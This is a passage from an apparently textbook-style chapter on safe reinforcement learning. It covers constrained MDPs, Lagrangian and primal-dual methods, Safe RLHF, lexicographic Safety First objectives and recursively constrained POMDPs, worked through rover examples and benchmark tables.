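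The best policy in the rover example also depends on where the rover is likely to start, whereas an ordinary MDP has one policy that is best for every starting distribution. If the rover starts in the shade with probability $\beta$ greater than one half, the best $q$ is $(1-\beta)/\beta$. That is 2/3 when $\beta=0.6$, 1/3 when $\beta=0.75$, and 0 when the rover is certain to start in the shade. The chance of starting in the sun offsets, in expectation, the charge that the rover spends when it starts in the shade. If the rover starts in the shade and solves the problem again from there, it is not allowed to move at all, so it abandons its original plan.

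### Why the right penalty still fails

A designer might hope to find the right exchange rate between reward and cost and build it into the reward. The exchange rate is called a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. With reward $R(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)$, an ordinary agent maximises $J-\lambda C$, and no separate limit is needed. In the rover example this is

$$J-\lambda C=0.25(1+\lambda)+0.75(1-\lambda)\,q.$$

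If $\lambda$ is 0.99, the best policy always moves, which breaks the limit. If $\lambda$ is 1.01, the best policy never moves, which wastes half the available return. At $\lambda=1$ the last term vanishes and every policy scores 0.5. The policy with $q=1/3$ is then optimal, but so is the policy that always moves, and the agent cannot determine from the reward which to choose.

Szepesvári calls the hope for a perfect exchange rate the scalarization fallacy. For any single reward in an MDP, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. If every deterministic policy is either unsafe or wasteful, no reward can make the right policy, which must be randomized, the only optimal one. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time. Knowing the opponent's strategy therefore does not help a player find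 the one strategy that nobody can exploit.

A penalty on the excess alone would work. Suppose the objective subtracts $2\max(0,\,C(\pi)-d)$ from $J(\pi)$. In the example, the objective rises with $q$ up to 1/3 and falls after that, so its only maximum is at the correct value. But this penalty is not a reward, because it depends on the average over all possible runs and cannot be computed from a single run.

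### Why only weighted sums can become rewards

The rover example concerns the best policy, whereas Theorem 1 of Skalse and Abate, used in the previous section, concerns the ranking of all policies. If an objective depends only on the expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$ under rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$, a single reward can give the same ranking as the objective only if some weighted sum $w_1R_1+\dots+w_kR_k$ does.

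The proof uses the fact that the expected return under any reward is a linear function of the policy's visit frequencies, or occupancy measure. If a single reward $R$ reproduces the ranking, then two policies with the same $J_1,\dots,J_k$ must have the same return under $R$, because the objective ranks them equally. The possible occupancy measures fill enough of the surrounding space that this also holds at points that no policy can reach. Since the return under $R$ is linear and cannot change while $J_1,\dots,J_k$ stay fixed, it must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

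Skalse and Abate point out the similarity to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that if a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

In a corollary on cost limits, Skalse and Abate rank policies that meet the limit by reward, put them all above the policies that break it, and rank the rest by how close they come to meeting it. No single reward gives this ranking, except in three degenerate cases: every policy meets the limit, no policy can do better than just meet it, or the reward and the safety score already rank all policies identically.

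For the rover, more movement is better among safe policies and less is better among unsafe ones, so the ranking peaks at $q=1/3$. Every weighted sum of $J$ and $C$ is linear in $q$ and cannot peak there, so none reproduces this ranking. Adding memory to the state does not help, because each run is one of only three kinds (stay in the shade, move into the sun, or start in the sun), and the average score is still linear in $q$ however a designer scores them.

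### Adjusting the multiplier during learning

Reward-based algorithms are still useful for CMDPs if the reward is allowed to change during training. Primal-dual methods alternate between two steps. They improve the policy under the reward $R-\lambda c$, then update the multiplier according to how the policy did:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation, which rises while cost is over the limit and can fall when the policy is safely below it.

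Suppose the rover's multiplier starts at 0.95, $\eta$ is 0.4, and the learner finds the best policy for the current reward in every round. At 0.95 it always moves. Its cost is 0.5 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 1.15. At 1.15 it never moves. Its cost is 0.25 under the limit, so the multiplier falls to 1.05. It still never moves, so the multiplier falls to 0.95 and the cycle repeats. The learner moves in one round out of three, which matches the right policy on average, but it never uses that policy in any single round.

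Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, show that this works far more generally. They study goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, which include CMDPs as a special case, and prove that for some of these goals no fixed reward has the same best policies. They then treat learning as a game where one player picks the reward and the other picks the policy. If both players use suitable learning rules, the average of the policies approaches the solution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds. An operator can deploy this average by drawing one of the stored policies at random before each run. For the rover, a third of runs would then use a policy that would break the limit if used alone.

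Getting the latest policy to converge is harder. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, using different step sizes for the policy and the multiplier. When the policy changed slowly and the multiplier quickly, the policy converged, though with slow oscillations. With the speeds reversed, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes. Nearly all the CMDP papers that used two speeds had chosen the arrangement that didn't converge, and Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of the one that did.

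Oscillation is itself a safety problem, because the policy violates the limit during half of each swing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes oscillation to a delay in the multiplier, which at first penalises violations too little, then overshoots and makes the policy too cautious. The paper adds a quadratic penalty, which responds to a violation at once. A similar term also breaks ties between policies. At $\lambda=1$, subtracting the squared gap between expected cost and the limit leaves $q=1/3$ as the rover's only best policy.

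Other researchers borrow from control engineering. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed making the multiplier respond to the current violation and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and shows that the classic update and the 2020 version are special cases of its method. It reports less oscillation, but only in simulation.

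### Penalties and neural networks

In a CMDP, with the right multiplier, the best policy is one of those that optimise the penalised objective. This can fail when the designer optimises the weights of a neural network, because that problem is usually not convex. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit, say 0.5. The solution is $x=\pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87. With a fixed penalty $c$, the objective is $\cos x+c\sin x$. For $c$ below 1, its minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and exceeds the limit. For $c$ above 1, its minimum is at 0, where $\cos x$ is 1, the worst possible value. At $c=1$ the two endpoints tie, and $\pi/6$ is still not a minimum. A multiplier that changed during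 optimisation found the correct answer at every limit they tried, provided that they damped its changes enough.

Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed penalties on practical grounds. Designers cannot tell from a penalty coefficient how much harm the trained system will cause, so they find a suitable coefficient by trial and error. In one experiment, where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, finding the coefficient took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one.

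Even if a perfect penalty coefficient existed, there would still be an accountability argument for using a limit. Raising a stated limit on unsafe responses is a visible decision that others can contest, while lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

Their argument covers only non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference, and that a system may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data.

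### Is a cost limit a coherent preference?

If a reward cannot express a cost limit, the limit itself might be flawed. Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint can violate two of the axioms in their theorem, independence and continuity. Suppose a rover's expected wheel damage must not exceed 1. Drilling nearby has a reward of 5 and damage of 1, while exploring a crater has a reward of 10 and damage of 2. The team prefers drilling because the crater exceeds the limit. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a dust storm keeps the rover parked, with no reward and no damage. Planning to drill then has an expected reward of 2.5 and expected damage of 0.5, while planning to explore the crater has an expected reward of 5 and expected damage of 1. The crater plan is now within the limit, so the team prefers it. Independence rules out this reversal because the storm is equally likely under both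 plans.

For continuity, add a trip to take photographs, with a reward of 3 and damage of 1. Drilling is better than photography, and photography is better than the crater. Continuity requires some lottery between drilling and the crater to be exactly as good as photography. But any chance of the crater pushes expected damage above 1, which makes the lottery unacceptable, and with no chance of the crater the rover simply drills, which is better than photography. (Bowling and colleagues use a single environment with four histories for both violations. One of those histories would have to meet the constraint with room to spare in the first case and break it in the second. The rover's numbers avoid this clash.)

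Szepesvári concludes from the two-state example that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems that come with such constraints. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constraints do not always fit their notion of a goal. The storm example supports them. If no storm comes, the crater is as dangerous as it would have been under a clear forecast, but the plan allows it because a storm was possible. The same problem arises when the rover wakes in the shade and abandons its plan.

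However, a limit on an average makes sense when many runs draw on a common stock. A company with a thousand rovers and a thousand spare wheels cares about total damage, and less damage to some rovers leaves more wheels for the others. The designer could treat the whole fleet as one system and give it a large loss whenever it runs out of wheels. This scores each complete history of the fleet, so it satisfies the four classical axioms, and a reward can express it once the state includes the number of wheels left. With many independent rovers, the total damage is nearly certain to be close to its expected value, so a limit on each rover's expected damage is a good approximation and much easier to compute.

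This defence does not extend to a single irreplaceable machine or a single patient. There, a limit on expected cost allows good luck in one possible history to offset danger in another, and the objection from independence is serious. But an operator may have to obey such a limit anyway. A regulator's ceiling on average emissions binds a power company whatever the company prefers, so the company needs a model that can express the ceiling.

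### Constraints as the standard for safe exploration

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning adopted CMDPs largely for practical reasons. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed constrained learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm. They argued that a designer who uses a penalty cannot calculate in advance which coefficient will produce the desired level of safety. If the coefficient is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a coefficient that leads to a safe final policy does not account for safety during training.

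They also argued that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further does not make the system usefully safer. A constraint's threshold can be set at that point, whereas a weighted sum keeps rewarding further reductions.

Critics had objected that constraints only move the difficulty to specifying the cost function, where a mistake can still make the agent unsafe. Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. They conjectured that costs would transfer better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use in learning to assemble another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both tasks. This is plausible for physical contact, but transferring costs does not help with a harm that nobody thought to include.

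OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) accompanied the proposal. It is a set of simulated environments in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. Ray and colleagues gave each unsafe step a cost of 1 and set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They compared PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore cost, with versions of both that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty coefficient at every update. The table shows averages over 18 environments, relative to ordinary PPO.

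| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit, final policy | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods nearly eliminated the excess cost, but they lost two thirds or more of the return. With the four-legged robot, the hardest to control, PPO with a multiplier got no return. The multiplier methods did less well in the last column, which matters most for safe exploration, where they still incurred about a quarter of the cost of an agent that ignored safety. Ray and colleagues explain that standard methods of this kind have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. CPO did much worse than its inventors' earlier experiments had suggested. Ray and colleagues used only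 three random seeds per environment and tuned the settings by hand, so the large gaps in the table are more reliable than the small ones.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, made limits easier to set. They worked on video-game characters, for which each new behavioural requirement had meant adding a term to the reward and retuning it. They used costs that equal 1 when an unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted total, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is the share of discounted time that the agent spends on that behaviour, so a designer can ask for "at most 1% of the time" without knowing anything about the reward. They also normalised the multipliers so that the method could handle many constraints at once.

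*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Feng, 2025) finds that CMDP methods often exceed their cost limits by a wide margin, and attributes this to maximizing reward in each update. The best policy usually sits right at the limit, and the learner has only a noisy estimate of the policy's cost, so small errors push it over. Feng's algorithm becomes more cautious when a violation is likely. It reduced violations by up to 99% compared with leading alternatives, with similar task performance.

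### Constrained training of language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of human preferences supplies the reward. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which splits this signal between a reward model that scores how helpful a response is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) formulates the resulting problem as maximising expected helpfulness while keeping expected harmfulness at or below a threshold. This is a single-step CMDP, which Safe RLHF solves with PPO and a multiplier that changes during training.

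The expected cost is an average over prompts as well as responses. If the limit is 1, a model with a cost of 0.5 on 95% of prompts and 10 on the remaining 5% passes, because its average is 0.975. The limit does not protect the people who send that 5%.

Several later methods tighten or replace parts of this scheme. To account for noise in the cost estimate, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains the model under a pessimistic version of the limit, then runs a separate safety test based on an upper confidence bound for the cost. In experiments with three small models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, it produced safe models with high probability. That confidence applies to the average cost, not to the cost of each response. A 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian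 Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

Fixed penalties have also returned. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes one, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the multiplier vary but caps it at a maximum $\xi_{\max}$. A capped multiplier amounts to a penalty of $\xi_{\max}$ for each unit by which expected cost exceeds the threshold, so it avoids the ties that make an ordinary penalty fail. But the limit holds only if the cap is high enough. In the rover example, any cap above 1 gives the right policy, while with a cap of 0.9 the rover always moves and the limit has no effect. A developer who does not know beforehand how high the cap must be has to guess, which brings back some of the trial and error that constraints were supposed to remove.

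## Giving safety absolute priority

A cost limit lets an agent cause as much harm as the limit allows, and a penalty lets it trade harm for reward at a fixed rate. Some harms seem to require a stricter rule, under which no gain in reward can justify any loss of safety. A team with one irreplaceable rover might want it to minimize its probability of being lost, and to collect rocks only in ways that do not raise that probability.

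This is a lexicographic order. Expected reward matters only when two policies are equally safe, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters are the same. Such a preference violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because no reward can make up for a chance of disaster, however small, but it can still satisfy their other three axioms.

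### Utility without continuity

Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility themselves, as *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) recounts. The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in 1954. Hausner's theorem states that a preference satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when there is a list of utilities $u_1,\dots,u_d$ such that

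$$A \succsim B \iff (u_1(A),\dots,u_d(A)) \;\ge_{\text{lex}}\; (u_1(B),\dots,u_d(B)).$$

We compare two lotteries by the first number in each list, and move to the next number only if there is a tie. Each $u_i$ is an average over outcomes, as in ordinary expected utility. If the continuity axiom holds, a list of one number is enough.

Under the theorem, there is no exchange rate between the levels. The second utility counts only when the first is tied, so adding any multiple of the first utility to the second does not change any comparison.

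In *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) add that a preference over $n$ outcomes never requires more than $n-1$ levels, while one over infinitely many outcomes may require infinitely many levels unless it meets a further condition. In an example they describe from the economist John Chipman, an investor first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth among gambles with the same probability of ruin.

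### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem does not fix the number of levels. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, found a simple condition that leads to exactly two. They single out one critically unsafe outcome, $o^\dagger$, and assume an axiom that they call Safety First. For all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and every $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q.$$

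Adding any chance of disaster to the best safe lottery makes it worse than the worst safe lottery. Shakerinava and colleagues keep the continuity axiom for comparisons among safe outcomes.

Every plan then consists of the probability $\alpha$ of staying safe and the lottery $p$ that the agent faces if it does. The agent always prefers the plan with the higher $\alpha$. Suppose one plan is safe with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.98. Both lose the rover at least 1% of the time, and independence lets us cancel this shared part. The rest of the first plan is completely safe, while the rest of the second has a 1 in 99 chance of disaster, so the axiom ranks the first higher.

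If $u'$ is the ordinary utility of safe outcomes, the two-part utility of a plan is

$$u=\big(\alpha-1,\;\alpha\,u'(p)\big).$$

The first number is minus the probability of disaster. The second is the expected reward given safety, multiplied by $\alpha$. Multiplying by $\alpha$ doesn't change the ranking, because the second number is used only to compare plans with the same $\alpha$.

To apply this to a sequence of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, the condition that the past never reverses the ranking of possible futures. If $e$ is a safe event that does not end the run and $\tau$ is whatever follows, then

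$$u_1(e\cdot\tau)=u_1(\tau), \qquad u_2(e\cdot\tau)=(1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau).$$

The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so a reward counts only if no disaster follows. A rover that sends back data from fifty rocks and is then lost scores the same as one lost on its first day. A team that thinks the rover that sent data did better does not have the preference these axioms describe, and would need a finer division of unsafe outcomes.

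### One policy for every starting state

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic MDP has a stationary deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Their proof constructs this policy by first solving an ordinary MDP for the top-priority score alone, then deleting every action in each state that falls short of the best attainable value. All policies that use only the remaining actions tie on the first score, so solving another ordinary MDP with just those actions maximises the second score.

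The proof assumes that later utility is always multiplied by a number below 1. In the Safety First model, the multiplier for safety is exactly 1, because a disaster next year is as bad as one today. The conclusion still holds if rewards are discounted. When the agent takes only the remaining actions, its best attainable probability of safety stays constant on average. Its probability of surviving to any given step is at least that high, so the agent achieves the best attainable probability over the whole run.

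A CMDP may have no such policy, as in the battery-powered rover example. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which a cost limit violates and a lexicographic objective satisfies.

The theorem covers finite MDPs, so it does not apply directly to a belief MDP, which has infinitely many states. But a POMDP that runs for a fixed number of steps has finitely many histories, and each history can serve as a state. Such a POMDP therefore has a best policy that needs no randomness, though it may need a lot of memory.

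*Beyond Scalar Rewards* illustrates the objective with a small grid on which an agent takes four steps. Grey squares offer rewards. Each time the agent leaves a green, red or blue square, a disaster occurs with probability 0.1, so a route with one such departure is safe with probability 0.9 and a route with two is safe with probability 0.81. From the green square, the larger rewards are on the right but the safer route is on the left, so the agent goes left, and would do so even if the rewards on the right were a thousand times larger. From the red square, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right to collect more reward.

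### Would a very large penalty do?

A designer might reply that an ordinary reward can achieve the same thing if disaster carries a large enough penalty. Suppose one policy has an expected reward of 10 and a disaster probability of 0.001, while a safer one has an expected reward of 9 and a disaster probability of 0.0009. With a penalty of $K$ for disaster, the safer policy wins when

$$9-0.0009K>10-0.001K, \quad\text{that is, when } K>10{,}000.$$

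If the two probabilities differed by only one in a hundred million, $K$ would have to exceed 100 million. In general, the penalty has to exceed the extra reward divided by the extra probability of disaster.

In a known finite model, some finite $K$ makes the right policy optimal, because there are only finitely many stationary deterministic policies and so the differences in safety that matter cannot be arbitrarily small. But no single $K$ works in every model, because for any $K$ there is an environment where the difference in probability is too small for that $K$ to make the right policy optimal.

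Even in a single known model, the penalty guarantees only that the best policy ranks first, not that the others are ranked correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking of all policies, except when only one of the objectives affects the ranking. For example, suppose a third policy leaves the rover idle, with no reward and a disaster probability of 0.0009, and a mixture uses the first policy 5% of the time and the second policy otherwise. The mixture has an expected reward of 9.05 and a disaster probability of 0.000905, so Safety First ranks it below idling. With a penalty of a million, however, the mixture scores −895.95 and ranks above idling, which scores −900. A larger penalty would correct this case, but a mixture that used the first policy rarely enough would still rank above idling.

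Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, defend penalties, and argue that designers should look for a better reward function before adding a separate cost. They study tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and give a formula for a sufficient penalty:

$$K>(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

Here $D$ is the longest expected duration of the task under any policy. $C$, called controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the largest difference in their probability of a safe ending from any starting state. $C$ is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. If rewards span a range of 1, $D$ is 100 steps and $C$ is 0.0001, the formula gives a penalty of a million. If two policies are equally safe from every state, $C$ is zero and the formula gives no answer, although a lexicographic agent would use the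 reward to break such a tie.

Much smaller penalties are enough when no small probabilities are involved. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty for a world where a safe action lets the agent stay safe forever, while an unsafe one leads to disaster within $H$ steps and a penalty at every step after that. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and $H=10$, a penalty of 0.7 per step is enough.

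Choosing an enormous penalty to be on the safe side can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties had this effect in a grid with lava, where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Their algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far, so it doesn't have to be set by hand.

### Three solutions to one problem

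Shakerinava and colleagues compare a constraint, a penalty and a lexicographic order on a path-planning problem in which an agent has to reach a target and the direct path crosses a dangerous region. The lexicographic order and a constraint of zero risk both give a path around the region. A penalty, or a constraint that permits some risk, gives a shorter path that spends some time inside it.

The result depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a rover has four routes to a target.

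| Route | Length | Probability of losing the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 4 km | 0.02 |
| Along the edge | 6 km | 0.01 |
| Around | 9 km | 0.001 |
| Far around | 12 km | 0.001 |

If the team wants the shortest route with a risk of at most 0.01, the rover goes along the edge. If the team instead adds to the route's length a penalty of $\lambda$ kilometres times the probability of loss, the rover goes straight across when $\lambda$ is below 200, along the edge when $\lambda$ is between 200 and about 333, and around when $\lambda$ is above that. A lexicographic rover goes around, and uses length only to reject the 12 km route.

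Now suppose loose rocks add 0.01 to the risk of every route. No route then meets the constraint, so the constrained problem has no solution. The other two methods choose the same routes as before, because the differences between routes have not changed.

### When every action carries some risk

If the rover can stay parked at no risk, the lexicographic rule keeps it parked forever. If parking is slightly risky too, the rover does whatever minimises total risk, and the value of the rocks almost never affects its choice.

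Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, object to a strict order because exact ties are highly unlikely in practice, so the agent would often have a single best policy for the first objective and would ignore all the others. The four-step grid has ties only because every coloured square carries a risk of exactly 0.1. An agent that learns its risks from experience will have slightly different estimates for two equally safe actions, and will choose between them because of errors in those estimates.

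The same logic gives remote possibilities great influence. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) proves the counterpart of the Safety First result for outcomes so good that any chance of one outweighs everything below it. The historical example is Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs all worldly concerns. A rover that follows Safety First would likewise give up a season of research to reduce its probability of loss by one in a trillion.

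Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be less common in practice. They suggest using these objectives to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. This use is more promising. If a program can do its work in many ways that have no chance of breaching the sandbox, these tie at zero risk, and the program can choose among them by reward.

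*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) argues that a strict order is too rigid because it rules out even a minimal risk that would save a great deal of money. The paper lets the agent give up as much as $\delta$ of the first objective, called the slack, to improve the second. In each state, the agent keeps every action whose value for the first objective is within $(1-\gamma)\delta$ of the best. Because later losses are discounted, losing that much at every step adds up to at most $\delta$. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$, an action may fall short by up to 0.0005. For an undiscounted probability of disaster, $\gamma$ is 1 and the formula leaves no slack, so a designer would have to divide $\delta$ over a fixed number of steps.

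Allowing slack gives up the absolute priority of safety and makes the agent's choice depend on options it does not take. Suppose the rover is choosing among the four original routes and may accept a risk up to 0.009 above the minimum. The minimum is 0.001, so the limit is 0.010 and the rover can go along the edge. If a 20 km route with no risk opens, the minimum drops to zero and the limit to 0.009, which rules out the edge. The rover then takes the 9 km route, although the risk along the edge has not changed.

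In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues use a tolerance only to aid learning. Their policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy in small steps, improve the first objective quickly and the second more slowly, while holding the first close to the level it has reached. The tolerance shrinks towards zero during training, so the final policy should respect the strict order. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how permanent slack, whether absolute or relative, can prevent an agent from reaching its goal.

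Wray and Zilberstein extend slack to POMDPs. Their example is a car that can drive itself on major roads but cannot directly observe whether its driver is tired. Travel time has first priority, and slack lets the car take a slightly longer route so that it can drive itself when the driver is probably tired. They prove that exact planning keeps the added travel time within $\delta$ at every belief. Their faster algorithm plans for only a sample of beliefs, so it must reduce the slack to allow for approximation error. If the sample is too sparse, the slack it can safely use falls to zero.

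## Limits on expected cost when the state is hidden

A constrained POMDP, or CPOMDP, limits the expected cost of the actions of an agent that does not see the state. It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ to a POMDP, just as a CMDP adds them to an MDP. The aim is still to maximise $J(\pi)$ while keeping the expected discounted cost $C(\pi)$ at or below $d$, but the policy chooses actions from the history. The planner computes the cost of an action as its average over the belief, $c(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)c(s,a)$. As in a CMDP, the best policy may have to randomise its choice of actions.

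The limit applies to the expected cost as calculated at the start of the run. An agent with sensors learns more about the danger during the run, but the definition does not require the updated expected cost to stay within the limit.

### A rover that detects rocks and drives on

A cave rover example from Ho and colleagues shows how a limit on expected cost can fail. Driving through a tunnel has a cost of 10 in wheel damage if the tunnel is rocky and 0 if it is clear, and the expected total cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A offers more reward than tunnel B, which is clear with probability 1 under the rover's belief.

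As before, a report of rocks raises the rover's belief that A is rocky from 0.5 to 0.8, so entering A then has an expected cost of 8. After a report of clear ground, the expected cost is only 2. The two reports are equally likely beforehand, so a plan to enter A after either one has an expected cost of

$$0.5\times 8+0.5\times 2=5.$$

This plan meets the limit. Since A has the higher reward, the optimal policy enters A whatever the sensor reports, even though B is available and safe.

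Even a perfect sensor would not help. Entering A would cost 10 when the sensor reported rocks and 0 when it reported clear ground, so the average would still be 5, and the rover would drive onto rocks even after the sensor had reported them.

Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In half of all runs, the agent chooses an action whose expected cost, given its current information, exceeds the limit, because lower costs in the other half keep the average within it. The researchers stress that the behaviour comes from how the problem is formulated, not from the algorithms that solve it. Forbidding random choices does not prevent it, because the policy that always enters A is deterministic.

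### Why replanning changes the plan

Most planning algorithms rely on Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, if a policy is optimal from the start, what remains of it after any history is optimal for the problem that starts there. A planner can therefore work backwards, finding the best action for each late situation first and using the results to choose earlier actions.

A CPOMDP breaks this principle. Let $x$ be the expected cost after a report of rocks and $y$ the expected cost after a report of clear ground. The limit requires $0.5x+0.5y\le 5$. If $y$ is 2, $x$ can be as high as 8 and the rover may enter A. If $y$ were 4 because the rover had some other reason to incur cost after a clear report, $x$ could be at most 6 and the rover could not enter A. The right action after a report of rocks therefore depends on what the rover would have done had the report been clear.

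Replanning after every observation, the usual remedy for an imperfect plan, can make matters worse in a CPOMDP. In a simplified version of the cave given by Ho and colleagues, heading for A and entering it after either report has a total reward of 12. Choosing B at the outset has a reward of 10 and, in this version, an expected cost of 5 as well. The best initial plan is therefore to head for A. But if the rover then detects rocks and solves the problem again with a limit of 5, it turns back to B, for a reward of less than 10. In their experiments, a planner that did this had an average reward of only 6.12. It would have done better to choose B at the outset, but its initial plan did not account for the later replanning.

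### A cost budget for every history

Ho and colleagues propose a stricter model, the recursively constrained POMDP. The agent has a cost budget, which starts at the limit $d$ and changes after every action:

$$d(h_0)=d, \qquad d(h_{t+1})=\frac{d(h_t)-c(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

At every history the policy can reach, the expected cost from then on must not exceed the current budget. To get the budget for the next step, the action's expected cost is subtracted from the current budget and the result is divided by $\gamma$. The division is needed because costs one step away count for slightly less than costs now. With $\gamma=0.95$ and a budget of 5, an action with an expected cost of 1 leaves a budget of $4/0.95$, or about 4.2.

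In the cave, using the sensor is free, so with no discounting the budget is still 5 after either report. The model therefore forbids entering A after a report of rocks, when it would cost 8, but allows it after a clear report, when it would cost 2.

The remedy is to add the remaining damage allowance to the belief, a form of state augmentation. The pair $(b_t,d(h_t))$ is Markov, because the next pair depends only on the current pair, the action and the observation. Bellman's principle then holds again, so a planner can work backwards.

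However, the budget falls by the expected cost, and later evidence does not correct the deduction. If the rover enters A after a clear report, its budget falls by only 2, even if it then finds its wheels shredded and the actual cost is 10. To make the budget track real damage, a designer has to include that damage in the state and let the agent observe it.

Randomisation is no longer necessary. Suppose an optimal policy chooses randomly between two actions at some history. The history records which action the agent took, so each action leads to its own set of later histories, and the budget must hold at every one of them. Each action is therefore acceptable by itself, and the agent can always take the one with the higher expected reward. This argument fails in an ordinary CPOMDP, where an action that breaks the limit may be acceptable if the policy randomises between it and a low-cost action.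 The result requires at least one policy that can stay within budget for the whole run.

### How the planner works, and how well

ARCS, an algorithm by Ho and colleagues, builds a tree of possible histories. It first computes a policy that minimizes cost, ignoring reward, and uses this policy as a fallback wherever the tree ends. It then keeps extending the tree, half the time at random and half towards histories that seem likely to yield high reward. After each extension, it updates upper and lower bounds on the reward and cost of each action, and discards actions that exceed the budget or cannot be optimal.

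The difficult part is showing that the fallback will stay within budget forever. ARCS pessimistically assumes that every future step incurs $C_{\max}$, the highest cost the fallback could incur at any belief. With a budget of 5, $C_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, this guarantees only five more steps, because the discounted total passes 5 at the sixth. A permanent guarantee requires a budget of at least $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)=20$, or a fallback that incurs no further cost. If ARCS stops, its policy is within budget and close to optimal, but on some problems it may never stop.

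Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, a planner for ordinary CPOMDPs, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step. They used the simplified cave, a larger cave with three tunnels, the tiger problem with a cost limit, and three sizes of RockSample, in which a rover chooses which rocks to sample. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the budget fell below zero.

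| Problem | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| RockSample, small | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
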